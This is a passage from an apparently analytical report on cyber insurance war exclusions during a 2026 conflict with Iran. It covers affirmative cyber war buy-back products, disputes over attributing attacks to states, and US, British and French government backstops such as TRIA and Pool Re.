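Stryker's quarterly report for the period of the attack does not mention an insurance recovery, and the trade press named no insurer that had received or refused a claim. No lawsuit over insurance cover for the attack is publicly known. Companies do not usually have to announce insurance claims, so Stryker may have made or settled one privately.

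### Other attacks during the conflict

In late July 2026, attacks hit the control systems of water utilities in at least seven American states. More than thirty of the affected systems were in Minnesota and nine in Michigan (Snape, 2026, *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*). Several utilities switched to manual operation, and officials said the water stayed safe. Federal investigators were considering whether Iranian hackers were responsible but had not reached a conclusion.

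Steph Barnes, an analyst at the cyber insurer Resilience, thought the attacks were probably "a tit for tat retaliation based on the kinetic conflict". An insurer could use that argument to call them part of the war. A small town with a Type 3 policy could then lose its cover, even though the damage was far too small to impair the United States. But Barnes also said the political climate might have inspired more groups to attack, and the revised LMA clauses would not exclude attacks by a group that the war had merely inspired. Snape reported no claims or refusals.

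The second case drew attention because of the war, although the attacks happened long before it. On 18 August 2026 American prosecutors unsealed a new indictment of seventeen people connected with the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that prosecutors accused the group of breaking into 144 American universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies, often for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The campaign ran until at least December 2017. The companies spent more than $20 million on investigation and repairs, about half a million dollars each on average.

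Rosanes concluded that cyber policies would probably pay victims of similar attacks, because thefts from companies rarely reach the threshold in LMA5567. That is right in peacetime, but it would have been a risky assumption in April 2026, when an insurer could have argued that the thefts were part of a war and therefore excluded whether or not they reached the threshold.

The public record of the conflict contains one large destructive attack, on a company that mostly insured itself, and some small attacks whose perpetrators are unconfirmed. No insurer is known to have refused a claim from the conflict under a war exclusion. This is little evidence of how insurers would respond if an attack led to large claims on policies they had sold.

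### If the attackers had used AI

If Iranian officers had used AI agents to find a way into Stryker's network, take over an administrator's account and send the commands that erased the laptops, the result under the clauses would be the same, because the same state would have attacked the same company during the same war.

AI would not necessarily have made this attribution harder. The FBI traced Handala through the websites where it boasted, and the group would have left that trail whatever tools it had used for the break-in. A state that uses an attack as propaganda wants people to know roughly who did it. Attribution would be harder if a state stayed silent, or if a lone sympathiser used AI agents to do what previously took a team and then claimed the attack in Handala's name. The revised clauses should cover a loss caused by the sympathiser, but the insurer could dispute cover by pointing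 to the public claim of responsibility, the war and the plausible target.

The larger change would be in the number of victims. A person or small team using agents could try the same method on hundreds of companies in a week, because many companies manage their devices with the same software. Suppose 500 insured companies, all with Type 3 policies, each lost $20 million, for a total of $10 billion. If insurers proved that Iran had attacked all of them as part of the war, they would owe nothing, even though no single loss came close to impairing a state. If they could prove it for only the 200 companies that Handala named on its website, they would owe $6 billion to the other 300, each of which would argue that somebody else had attacked it.

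## Insurers selling cover for cyber war, 2023 to 2026

A company with a Type 3 policy could lose all its cover for an attack like the one on Stryker if its insurer proved that Iran had carried it out as part of the war. Since 2023 a few insurers have offered to sell some of that cover back through what the market calls a buy-back, which expressly covers attacks that the ordinary policy excludes.

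Lloyd's requires syndicates that insure these losses to do so in a separate grant of cover, and has said it expects customers to buy the cover back "where there is appetite". Tom Draper, head of UK insurance at Coalition, told Dyson in 2023 that nobody would have complained if Lloyd's had described its rule as affirmative cover for cyber war. Hardly anyone was selling that cover at the time, though he may be right about the complaints.

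### What the insurers offer

Trium Cyber, which began underwriting at the start of 2023, was an early seller of cyber war cover. The Insurer's *Trium Cyber receives Lloyd’s approval for first-of-its-kind war exclusion buyback option* reported that Trium's chief executive saw the buyback as a placeholder while the market worked through its problems with the exclusion wording. The buyback's limit, price and terms are not public.

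The American insurer Markel followed in May 2025. Its London team offered to pay up to $5 million per customer for "indirect losses arising from an act of war", whether or not anyone had declared the war. Markel designed the product for large companies whose insurers were replacing a Type 4 exclusion with a stricter one, and it could sit on top of a cyber policy from Markel or any other insurer (Markel, 2025). Markel set aside a fixed total for the product but did not publish that total or a price.

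Markel's product restores a little of the cover that a Type 3 clause removes for wartime losses outside the warring countries. It would probably not help a company that a state deliberately targeted, as Iran's hackers seem to have targeted Stryker, because such a loss is hard to call indirect.

Canopius, an insurer that operates at Lloyd's, launched a broader product on 27 April 2026, two months into the war with Iran. According to Canopius (2026), it covers state-sponsored attacks that are part of a physical conflict, as well as those that significantly affect a country's operations, whether or not there is a war. These are the two main kinds of loss that Type 2 and Type 3 clauses exclude. The announcement does not limit the cover to bystanders.

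Canopius offers up to $10 million of cyber war cover per customer, according to its *Cyber War Insurance*, but the limit may be lower depending on the customer's other insurance and how much risk the underwriters will accept. The customer must hold an ordinary cyber policy on which Canopius leads the primary layer, the one that pays first. Like that policy, the war cover pays for both the customer's own losses and claims others make against the customer. Canopius assesses each applicant individually and has not published a price.

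The broker Miller placed the first policy under this programme by early June, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Miller places first affirmative cyber war policy*. In its *News & Insights*, Miller calls it the first affirmative cyber war policy in the Lloyd's market. If so, either nobody had bought Trium's option or Miller does not count such options. The client, limit and price are not public.

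In July 2026 the Lloyd's syndicate run by Antares backed a similar product for American operators of electricity, water and gas infrastructure. Canopius helped develop the wording and Lloyd's approved it, according to Musselwhite (2026), *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers*. Antares sells the cover through a lineslip, in which several insurers agree in advance to share the business that a lead underwriter accepts. The lineslip has a total cap and a cap for each client, but Antares has not published either cap or a price.

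These operators have an unusually strong reason to buy, because even in peacetime an attack on a national grid alone could impair the state and leave the grid's owner without its ordinary cover.

### Who has to prove that a state was responsible

The insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, but the customer must first show that the policy covers that kind of loss. Pan American could do this easily because it had an all-risks policy. A cyber war policy covers only particular causes, so unless the policy provides otherwise, the customer must show that a state was behind the attack and that the attack was part of a war or did enough harm to a country.

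Lockton called the tests in war exclusions "intentionally stringent" and presented this as a protection for customers. If a buy-back repeats those tests, the same strictness protects the insurer. Similarly, if AI makes attacks harder to attribute, that would help a customer whose insurer relies on an exclusion but hurt one who claims under a buy-back. A company with wiped computers is unlikely to have the intelligence or the AI provider's logs that could show who was responsible.

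The company may also have to argue to its ordinary insurer that nobody can prove Russia was responsible and then, if it loses, argue to the buy-back insurer that Russia was responsible. This does no harm if one court hears both claims and makes one finding, but separate courts or arbitrators may reach different findings.

Suppose the two claims go to different tribunals, and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding that the attack was part of a war. If the findings were independent, there would be a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the ordinary insurer proved its exclusion and the company then failed to prove the same facts against the buy-back insurer, so that neither insurer paid the company. The tribunals would see much the same evidence, so the real chance would be lower, but not zero.

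Small differences in wording can create the same gap. Stewarts' *War and Political Risk* (2026) describes a dispute over the *Win Win*, a ship that Indonesia detained in 2019, in which the insurers relied on an American exclusion clause in a war-risks policy. The English Court of Appeal refused to assume that the clause meant the same as a similar English one, because their wording and drafting histories differed.

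The LMA's exclusions refer to a "major detrimental impact" on a state, while the Canopius product page refers to "widespread operational disruption across a country". A court might find that an attack on a defence ministry had a major detrimental impact without causing widespread disruption. If the Canopius contract used the same words as the web page, the victim could be left without cover under either policy.

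### Writing the two policies to meet

Aviation insurers avoid this gap by defining war cover in terms of what the all-risks cover excludes. AerCap, a company that leases aircraft to airlines, claimed for 116 planes stranded in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025) describes its policy. Section One covered all risks except a list of war and political causes. Section Three covered "claims excluded from Section One" because of similar causes, including war, sabotage and seizure by a government. AerCap could claim under both sections in the alternative and leave the insurers to argue over which one applied.

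The insurers argued for three years over who should pay for aircraft that Russian airlines had kept. AerCap put its loss at $2.051 billion, but the war section of its cover would pay at most $1.2 billion and was underwritten by a different group of insurers from the all-risks section. The war insurers said the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the planes, while the all-risks insurers blamed the Russian government. The trial of claims by AerCap and several other companies lasted five months and involved more than fifty barristers, according to the Commercial Court's summary of the judgment, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). In June 2025 the court held that a Russian order of 10 March 2022 banning the export of the aircraft had caused the loss, so the war insurers had to pay. AerCap's legal costs alone were an estimated £81 million, according to Stewarts.

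If the wording of the two sections meets, a claim cannot fall outside both, though a dispute can still be slow and expensive. Stewarts thinks the case will be instructive for disputes over cyber war exclusions, because the judge decided what had caused the loss without hearing from the Russian decision-makers. He relied on the leasing companies' witnesses, public information and experts on Russian politics and aviation. That offers some encouragement to customers who have to prove that a state carried out a cyberattack, but they will not have a published government order to rely on, which was the decisive evidence in this case.

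Canopius comes closest to the aviation model by insisting on leading the ordinary policy as well, which it says ensures "full alignment" between the two covers. An insurer that refused an ordinary claim because the attack was an act of war could not easily refuse the war claim by arguing the opposite. Markel's product can be added to another insurer's policy, so a gap between the two covers is more likely unless Markel agrees to pay whenever the other insurer's exclusion applies.

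Antares says its affirmative grant makes an attribution dispute less likely to decide whether a claim is paid. Its underwriter Nick Lang told Musselwhite that attribution to a hostile state is "a requirement for war cover to respond". Both can be true if the same insurer owes the same amount whether or not the attack is attributed to a hostile state, because it then gains nothing by disputing who was responsible.

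That is rarely true of a large company's whole programme. Suppose a company has $50 million of ordinary cover from five insurers in layers of $10 million. Canopius provides the bottom layer and also sells the company $10 million of war cover. After a total loss, Canopius owes $10 million whether or not the attack was part of a war. The other four insurers together owe $40 million only if it was not, so they still have strong reason to dispute attribution.

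### Why insurers cap the total and each client's share

A cap on each client's cover limits what an insurer can lose from an attack on one company, but it also needs a cap on its total cover in case one attack hits all its clients at once. If an insurer sells $5 million of war cover to each of forty companies, a single worm could cost it $200 million. If it can afford to lose only $50 million, it must sell that limit to no more than ten companies, or sell smaller limits to more of them.

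Lloyd's also pushes syndicates towards a fixed limit on total losses. Its 2024 bulletin says they should underwrite state-backed attacks in a "controlled and measurable way". A fixed limit is the simplest way to do this, because a syndicate that knows the most it can lose does not have to estimate how far malware might spread.

Customers should ask what a cap on the total means. It may only limit how much cover the insurer sells, in which case every customer keeps its full limit, or it may limit the claims the insurer pays. In the second case, if forty customers each claimed $5 million against a shared total of $50 million, they would either receive $1.25 million each or be paid in order until the money ran out. Neither Markel nor Antares has said publicly which kind it uses.

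Insurers also charge more because they must hold money for the worst case. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of cover to each of ten companies, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an event that makes all ten claim in full. The expected annual claim is $50,000 per company. But the insurer must keep $50 million available, and if its investors want 10 per cent a year for risking that money, each customer's share is $500,000. The annual premium would be $550,000 before expenses, eleven times the expected claim.

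If the chance of the event were 2 per cent, the premium would rise only to $600,000. In this example, the cost of capital affects the premium much more than the uncertain chance of an attack does. A real insurer can use the same capital to support other business, such as hurricane cover, so it would charge less. These figures are invented, and no insurer has published actual prices to compare them with.

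### How much of a loss the cover would replace

If a company lost $1.4 billion, the amount Merck claimed for NotPetya, and its cyber insurers proved that a war exclusion applied, a $5 million buy-back would pay less than 0.4 per cent of the loss. The table compares this with smaller losses, ignoring deductibles and assuming the buy-back covers the attack.

| Loss after the ordinary insurers refuse | Share paid by a $5 million limit | Share paid by a $10 million limit |
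|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 62.5% | 100% |
| $100 million | 5% | 10% |
| $1.4 billion | 0.36% | 0.71% |

The company would need 140 insurers providing $10 million each to replace the full $1.4 billion, far more than there are syndicates at Lloyd's. The cover is much more useful to a medium-sized company that might lose $8 million, but Markel designed its product for large companies. Chris Burgess, Markel's director of cyber, acknowledged that the insurer was starting with "a low limit".

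Insurers will provide far more cover for war at sea than for cyber war. In June 2026 a group led by Chubb offered up to $200 million of cover for damage to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and separately up to $200 million for shipowners' liabilities, according to Lloyd's (*Launch of new marine war risk consortium to support Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The strait was dangerous, but underwriters can count the ships there, and damage from a missile that hits one tanker does not spread to the others as malware can spread between computers.

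### Whether the risk is becoming priceable

Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback*, published in August 2026, described insurers as testing "whether a once-uninsurable risk can be priced". It also said that cyber policies had excluded state-backed attacks for three years, which overstates what most of them excluded. There is some evidence that the risk can be priced. The highest published limit doubled from $5 million to $10 million within a year, and Antares backed a wording developed with Canopius less than three months after Canopius launched its own product. They did this while hackers were attacking American companies during a war, when insurers might have been expected to withdraw.

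Data on the risk are poor. Markel said in its announcement that state-sponsored attacks made up 35 per cent of all breaches in 2024, a figure it took from a security company's collection of statistics. Even if the figure is right, most of those breaches would be espionage that an ordinary Type 3 policy covers in peacetime. An underwriter pricing war cover needs to know how often such attacks are part of a war or cripple a country, and there are very few examples.

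The reinsurer Swiss Re has argued that private cover cannot be enough. Its research institute's report with the London School of Economics, as described by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, treats "extreme cyber accumulation" as a risk that by definition exceeds what private insurers can carry. That definition does not show how large a loss the private market could cover, and a reinsurer has an interest in passing the largest losses to others. But the amounts on offer support the conclusion. If insurers sold $10 million of war cover to each of 100 companies, far more than they are known to have sold, the total of $1 billion would be less than Merck's claimed loss alone and a tenth of the highest estimates of what NotPetya cost worldwide.

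The two views are about different amounts of money. Insurers can price the first $10 million of a company's loss because they can absorb the loss if the price is wrong. A buyer can infer little from this about whether anyone would insure the next $500 million, which would require far more capital and probably reinsurers willing to share the risk. Much higher limits, published support from reinsurers, or an insurer that kept selling the cover after paying a large war claim would be better evidence that the market was maturing, but none of these is on the public record so far.

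Demand is uncertain too. Insurance Day's *Cyber underwriters remain confident in war exclusions* reported in 2026 that underwriters still trusted their exclusions, although some experts thought the conflict with Iran could test them. Buyers who share that confidence have a reason to pay for a buy-back, but others may prefer to save the premium because no insurer is known to have used a war exclusion to refuse a claim under a cyber policy. Some may also worry that their ordinary insurer could cite the purchase in a later dispute as proof that they knew the loss was excluded. A court should give that little weight, since a careful company might buy extra cover because it found the exclusion unclear.

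For a large company, $5 million or $10 million might pay for investigators, lawyers and the first days of restoring its systems. The company would have to bear the rest of an excluded loss unless a government scheme paid.

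## Government backstops for losses insurers will not carry, 2016 to 2026

The US Treasury's modelling suggests that one worm could, in an extreme year, cost American cyber insurers $49 billion, about twelve times their annual cyber premium. Since 2002, the US government has promised to pay part of insured terrorism losses above a set level. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that this backstop could apply to cyber policies.

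### What a catastrophic attack might cost

The newest official figures are in the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), which the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office sent to Congress in June. The office built model portfolios from the policies that insurers had reported for 2024 and simulated three kinds of attack on them, 10,000 times each. The last two columns of the table show losses that have a 0.1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year.

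| Attack | Insurers in the portfolio | Annual cyber premium | Average annual loss | Loss in a 1-in-1,000 year | Years of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at a leading email provider | 23 small insurers | $338 million | $20.5 million | Over $1.7 billion | 5 |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 larger insurers | $2.66 billion | $117.8 million | $13.9 billion | 5 |
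| Ransomware worm in a widely used operating system | 61 insurers of all sizes | $4.17 billion | $238.9 million | $49.2 billion | 12 |

In the model, the worm causes no loss in a 1-in-50 year and a $3.29 billion loss in a 1-in-100 year. The average loss is under 6 per cent of premium, which makes the risk look easier to afford than it is. An insurer could sell cyber policies for decades without learning anything about this risk from its own claims.

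These figures depend on strong assumptions. The worm infects most users of the operating system, and the model fills in details such as deductibles from a database of typical policies. The office also applied no exclusions or reinsurance. If a state had released the worm and insurers could prove it, many would refuse to pay under their war exclusions, and their customers would bear much of the $49.2 billion.

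A $49 billion worm would use up more than three years of worldwide cyber premiums, which Munich Re put at $15.3 billion in 2024. Most cyber insurers also sell other kinds of insurance and could draw on the capital they hold against all of it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 money, and reinsurers reimbursed roughly two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. They might well survive the worm too, but many would probably stop selling cyber cover.

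Most of the cost of cyberattacks is already uninsured. The Federal Insurance Office cited estimates that the 2017 WannaCry worm cost $4 billion worldwide, of which insurers paid $60 million, or 1.5 per cent. A backstop that pays insurers does not directly help companies without a policy.

### How the terrorism programme came to include cyber policies

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002. Insurers that sell certain commercial cover must offer to include terrorism, though customers can decline it. In return, the government reimburses part of what insurers pay after an attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as an act of terrorism.

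In December 2016 the Treasury confirmed that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act applies to cyber insurance, including standalone policies, if the insurer writes it in an eligible line. The Act also applies to cyber losses under eligible property or liability policies that neither mention nor exclude them. It does not apply to cyber cover written as professional liability. Insurers reported 11 per cent of their American cyber premium outside the eligible lines, and the Federal Insurance Office thought the true share was probably higher. A company's cyber policy may therefore lack federal support because of how the insurer classified it.

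Insurers reported $5.7 billion of eligible cyber premium for 2025. They attributed 3 per cent of the premium on standalone cyber policies to terrorism, down from 7 per cent in 2023.

### Whether a state's attack could count as terrorism

The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and can certify an act only if it meets all of these tests:

1. It was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
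2. It caused damage in the United States, with narrow exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions.
3. One or more individuals committed it to coerce American civilians, or to influence the US government by coercion.
4. It caused at least $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses.
5. It was not part of a war declared by Congress.

In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025), a statement for Congress, the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, warned that a cyberattack may fail any of the Act's requirements that an attack be violent or dangerous, be intended to coerce, and cause damage in the United States. Copying files, for example, is hardly violent and may endanger nobody, and the damage may be abroad if an American company keeps its data on foreign servers.

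The tests do not exclude attacks by governments, since a state's officers are individuals, but the purpose of such attacks may prevent certification. The White House described NotPetya, which wiped computers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. On that account its American victims were bystanders, and the attack would probably have failed the third test. Espionage would fail because a spy who wants to stay hidden is not trying to coerce anybody. If a state disabled an American power grid and demanded a change of policy, the attack would have a much better chance of certification.

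The statute's war test is narrower than the one in most cyber policies because it applies only to wars that Congress has declared. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration. An attack in an undeclared war could therefore qualify as terrorism under the statute and as part of a war under the policy. If the insurer could prove that the attack was part of a war, the customer would gain nothing from its status as terrorism.

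Certification also requires judging the attacker's purpose, which is hard to do before anyone knows who the attacker is. The American Academy of Actuaries told the Treasury that doubts about the origin of an attack, the status of the attackers and the time a public finding might take would leave "a great deal of uncertainty". AI agents that disguise who is behind an intrusion would add to the problem. There is also no precedent to draw on, because no certified attack has ever triggered the programme, as Hemenway (2026) noted in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

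### What the government would pay

Suppose the Secretary certifies an attack, and an insurer with $500 million of eligible premium in the previous year owes its customers $1 billion. The insurer first bears a deductible of 20 per cent of that premium, or $100 million. It then pays 20 per cent of the remaining $900 million, or $180 million, and the government pays the other $720 million.

The government pays nothing until insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year. It stops paying once total losses, including the share insurers pay, reach $100 billion. Above that cap, an insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing more, so its customers bear any further losses. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical cases.

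| Case | Eligible premium | Certified loss the policies cover | Deductible | Insurer's share above it | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized insurer | $500 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $180 million | $720 million |
| Large insurer | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small insurer, with no other losses in the industry | $50 million | $150 million | $10 million | $140 million | Nothing |
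| Medium-sized insurer whose exclusion removes $600 million of a $1 billion loss | $500 million | $400 million | $100 million | $60 million | $240 million |

The last row matters most for state-backed cyberattacks. The programme reimburses insurers only for what they owe under their policies, so it pays nothing towards an excluded loss. In that row, customers bear $600 million of the $1 billion loss, and they would bear all of it if the exclusion applied to the whole loss.

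The duty to offer terrorism cover does not solve this, because an insurer need only offer it on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. If the policy excludes a type of loss whatever its cause, the insurer need not cover that loss when terrorists cause it. Many insurers already rely on this rule to exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and a war or infrastructure exclusion in a cyber policy can similarly leave terrorism losses uncovered. The Treasury still counts excluded losses when it checks whether an attack reached the $5 million minimum for certification, so the Secretary could certify an attack mainly because of losses that the programme will not reimburse.

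Large deductibles further limit what the government would pay for a cyber catastrophe. The Treasury's three-year average of insurers' combined deductibles is $58.7 billion, more than the modelled $49.2 billion loss from the worm. If that loss fell on insurers in proportion to their eligible premium, every insurer would stay within its deductible and the government would pay nothing. In practice, the loss would fall mainly on insurers that sell a lot of cyber cover, so the government would pay some of them.

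In 2026, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. They estimated about $12.9 billion of cyber losses, eight times the losses from damaged property and injured workers. The government would pay about $4.4 billion of the cyber losses, and a little over half of that would go to captives, which have small deductibles because they collect little premium. A company that insures itself through a captive, as Stryker does for some risks, could therefore benefit more than one that buys cover from a large insurer, but only if the captive's policy covered terrorism and the Secretary certified the attack.

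When insurers' own payments are well below $58.7 billion, the Treasury must also recover 140 per cent of what it spent through a surcharge on commercial policies. Every commercial customer in the eligible lines would pay the surcharge, including those that had declined terrorism cover. In the first case above, the Treasury would collect about $1.01 billion for the $720 million it paid, so the programme would in effect be a loan to insurers that their customers repay.

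### The Treasury's caution and the auditors' open request

In June 2022 GAO asked the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether catastrophic cyber risk needs its own federal insurance response, and both agreed. In March 2024 the Treasury reported that it had finished an initial assessment and would explore what form a response should take. By April 2025 it had not told GAO when it would finish that work, and both recommendations were still open when GAO wrote to Congress that September.

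The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office reported in June 2026 that the programme can respond to a certified cyberattack, but that exclusions for catastrophic losses complicate this. It described a possible "protection gap" for attacks that most cyber policies do not cover, and promised to keep monitoring the market. The office was also working with the National Science Foundation on two university research centres, both still at the planning stage, that would improve the modelling of terrorism and catastrophic cyber risk.

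The companies and trade bodies that commented to the Treasury disagreed about what to do. The broker Aon said insurers increasingly exclude or limit cover for widespread infrastructure failure and for state attacks that impair a country. AEGIS, which insures utilities, wanted a separate cyber backstop because Congress had not designed the terrorism law for cyber losses. BOMA, which represents owners of commercial buildings, also preferred a separate law, partly because it did not want a cyber debate to reshape the terrorism insurance programme its members rely on.

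### The proposal for a federal cyber reinsurer

The most detailed proposal before the Treasury is in FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. It recommends a separate federal reinsurer that would pay once cyber losses across the industry passed a set level. Insurers would bear losses up to a fixed amount and a small share above it, and the government would pay most of the rest up to a cap. The Treasury would recover its money through a surcharge on policies, and insurers would have to share anonymous incident data.

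The trigger is the main difference from the terrorism programme. Nobody would have to certify an attack or determine the attacker's motive, so losses from criminal and state worms would count equally towards the industry total. This resembles the earlier idea of defining a cyber catastrophe by its scale, whoever caused it, but here scale would determine when the government pays rather than when the insurer stops paying.

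FDD's case rests on accumulation, the risk that one event causes many insured losses at once. This risk arises because three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies lead the cloud infrastructure market. FDD argues that AI increases the risk because an attacker could exploit a flaw found by an AI system at thousands of organisations before they fix it. Recent state-linked campaigns that used AI agents support the concern about speed, although none caused a catastrophe.

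The proposed reinsurer would not cover losses that policies exclude as war. FDD reasoned that insurers can at least roughly estimate the risks they already cover, and that the government could make those risks cheaper to carry. It thought insurers could not model state-backed attacks at all, so forcing them to cover such attacks would be a different kind of intervention. FDD suggested that if the government wanted to protect companies against cyber war, it should sell the insurance itself or use public money to help victims afterwards.

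The first option has a precedent in the war cover that Pan American bought from the American government in 1970. But the government could count the airline's aircraft and knew what each was worth. Setting a premium for a company's computers would be much harder, and the government would have to decide whether a foreign state was responsible for an attack while also being the insurer that would owe the money.

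The proposal would still help some victims of state attacks indirectly, because the reinsurer would share the cost of severe attacks that insurers suspected but could not prove were a state's. Victims of proven state attacks that their policies exclude would get nothing. To address this, FDD proposes narrowing the exclusions to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary, but it did not make this a condition of joining the scheme. Such a condition would give the government some influence over policy wording, although insurers might then demand that the government carry a larger share of the losses.

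The case against a government backstop rests mostly on the state of the private market. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners told the Treasury that cyber insurance is still developing but is "not showing the kind of broad availability issue" that followed the September 11 attacks. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which had supported Merck's insurers, acknowledged that large cyber events are hard to model and insure but thought private solutions were evolving to deal with them.

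Prices partly support these critics. American cyber premiums fell by about 7 per cent in 2024, mainly because insurers cut prices, which they would not normally do if cover were scarce. Premiums rose by nearly 11 per cent in 2025, but the credit rating agency Fitch attributed the growth to more policies, not higher prices. FDD's claim that a shortage of supply keeps prices high is therefore hard to reconcile with recent figures, although prices were still closer to their 2022 peak than to pre-2019 levels.

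The falling prices that critics cite are good evidence that the market for ordinary policies is not failing, but they are weak evidence against a gap in cover for the losses those policies exclude. A buyer can get a cheaper policy this year and still have no cover for an attack that cripples the country.

A federal reinsurer would also create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. GAO advised Congress to design any scheme to limit this hazard. Under FDD's plan, insurers would keep a share of losses, which would give them a reason to check their customers' security, but FDD conceded that insurers have not used their position to improve that security much.

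### Renewal of the terrorism programme in 2026

The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 29 June 2026 that would extend it to the end of 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress moves to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act until 2034*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September. The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026), and Hemenway reported that the chambers still had to agree on one text.

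Neither bill had become law by early December. On 7 December Newsroom America listed a terrorism insurance bill among those the House would vote on that week. The listing used the title of the Senate's bill, which suggests the House was about to consider the Senate's version.

Renewing TRIA would probably not change how it treats cyber policies. The Treasury described the Senate bill, as introduced, as an extension with no other changes, and the House bill as changing the certification process but not how the government and insurers share losses. The Treasury did not mention cyber in either description. According to *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* (Recamara, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but treated cyber as a problem left for later.

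A lapse would be worse for policyholders than a simple extension. Insurers told the Treasury that they would start excluding terrorism from policies that begin after 1 January 2027, because those policies would run past the expiry date.

### Britain and France

Insurers jointly own Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, which they set up with the government in 1993 after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. If Pool Re's funds run out, the Treasury provides the rest. Since 2018 it has covered physical damage that terrorists cause by remote digital means, such as a fire started through a factory's control system, and the income the owner loses as a result. It excludes war, and it does not cover lost data or income when nothing physical is damaged, so it would not help a British company that lost its computers as Merck did.

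Hackers shut down production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks in September 2025. The company reportedly had no cyber insurance in force. On 28 September the British government announced that it would guarantee a £1.5 billion bank loan to the company, mainly to protect its suppliers. A criminal group claimed the attack, so a war exclusion would probably not have blocked a claim even if the company had been insured.

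A guarantee protects the lender, because Jaguar Land Rover would still have to repay whatever it borrowed. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate by two percentage points, it would save the company at most £30 million a year. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that measures the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The loan gave the company cash when it needed it, but the organisations affected still bore nearly all of that cost. Ministers also decided after the attack whom to help, and a smaller employer could not count on the same treatment.

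France requires property policies that cover fire to also cover direct physical damage from terrorism, and the state backs the reinsurance through a company it owns. French criminal law can treat computer offences as terrorism if the aim is to disturb public order by intimidation or terror. But the compulsory cover requires physical damage, so wiped data would probably fall outside it, as in Britain.

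French law is also less favourable to victims of a state attack than American law. Under the French insurance code, if a policy does not cover foreign war, the customer has to prove that something else caused the loss, whereas an American insurer would have to prove that foreign war caused it. A French company whose attacker could not be identified might therefore lose a dispute that Merck would have won.

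### Where no scheme applies

When the policy excludes a loss and no government scheme applies, the victim bears it. Suppose an American company loses $100 million in an attack that its insurers prove was part of a war, and its $10 million buy-back pays in full. The company must cover the other $90 million from its own funds or by borrowing. If it is profitable enough, the loss reduces its 21 per cent federal income tax by up to $18.9 million. The remainder, at least $71.1 million, falls on its shareholders and, if the company fails, on its lenders, suppliers and employees.

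A publicly owned water utility pays no income tax, so it cannot use a tax deduction to recover part of an uninsured loss. It would have to raise its charges, cut its spending or ask the state or federal government for money. No American programme requires either government to pay for a cyberattack that an insurer has excluded as war.
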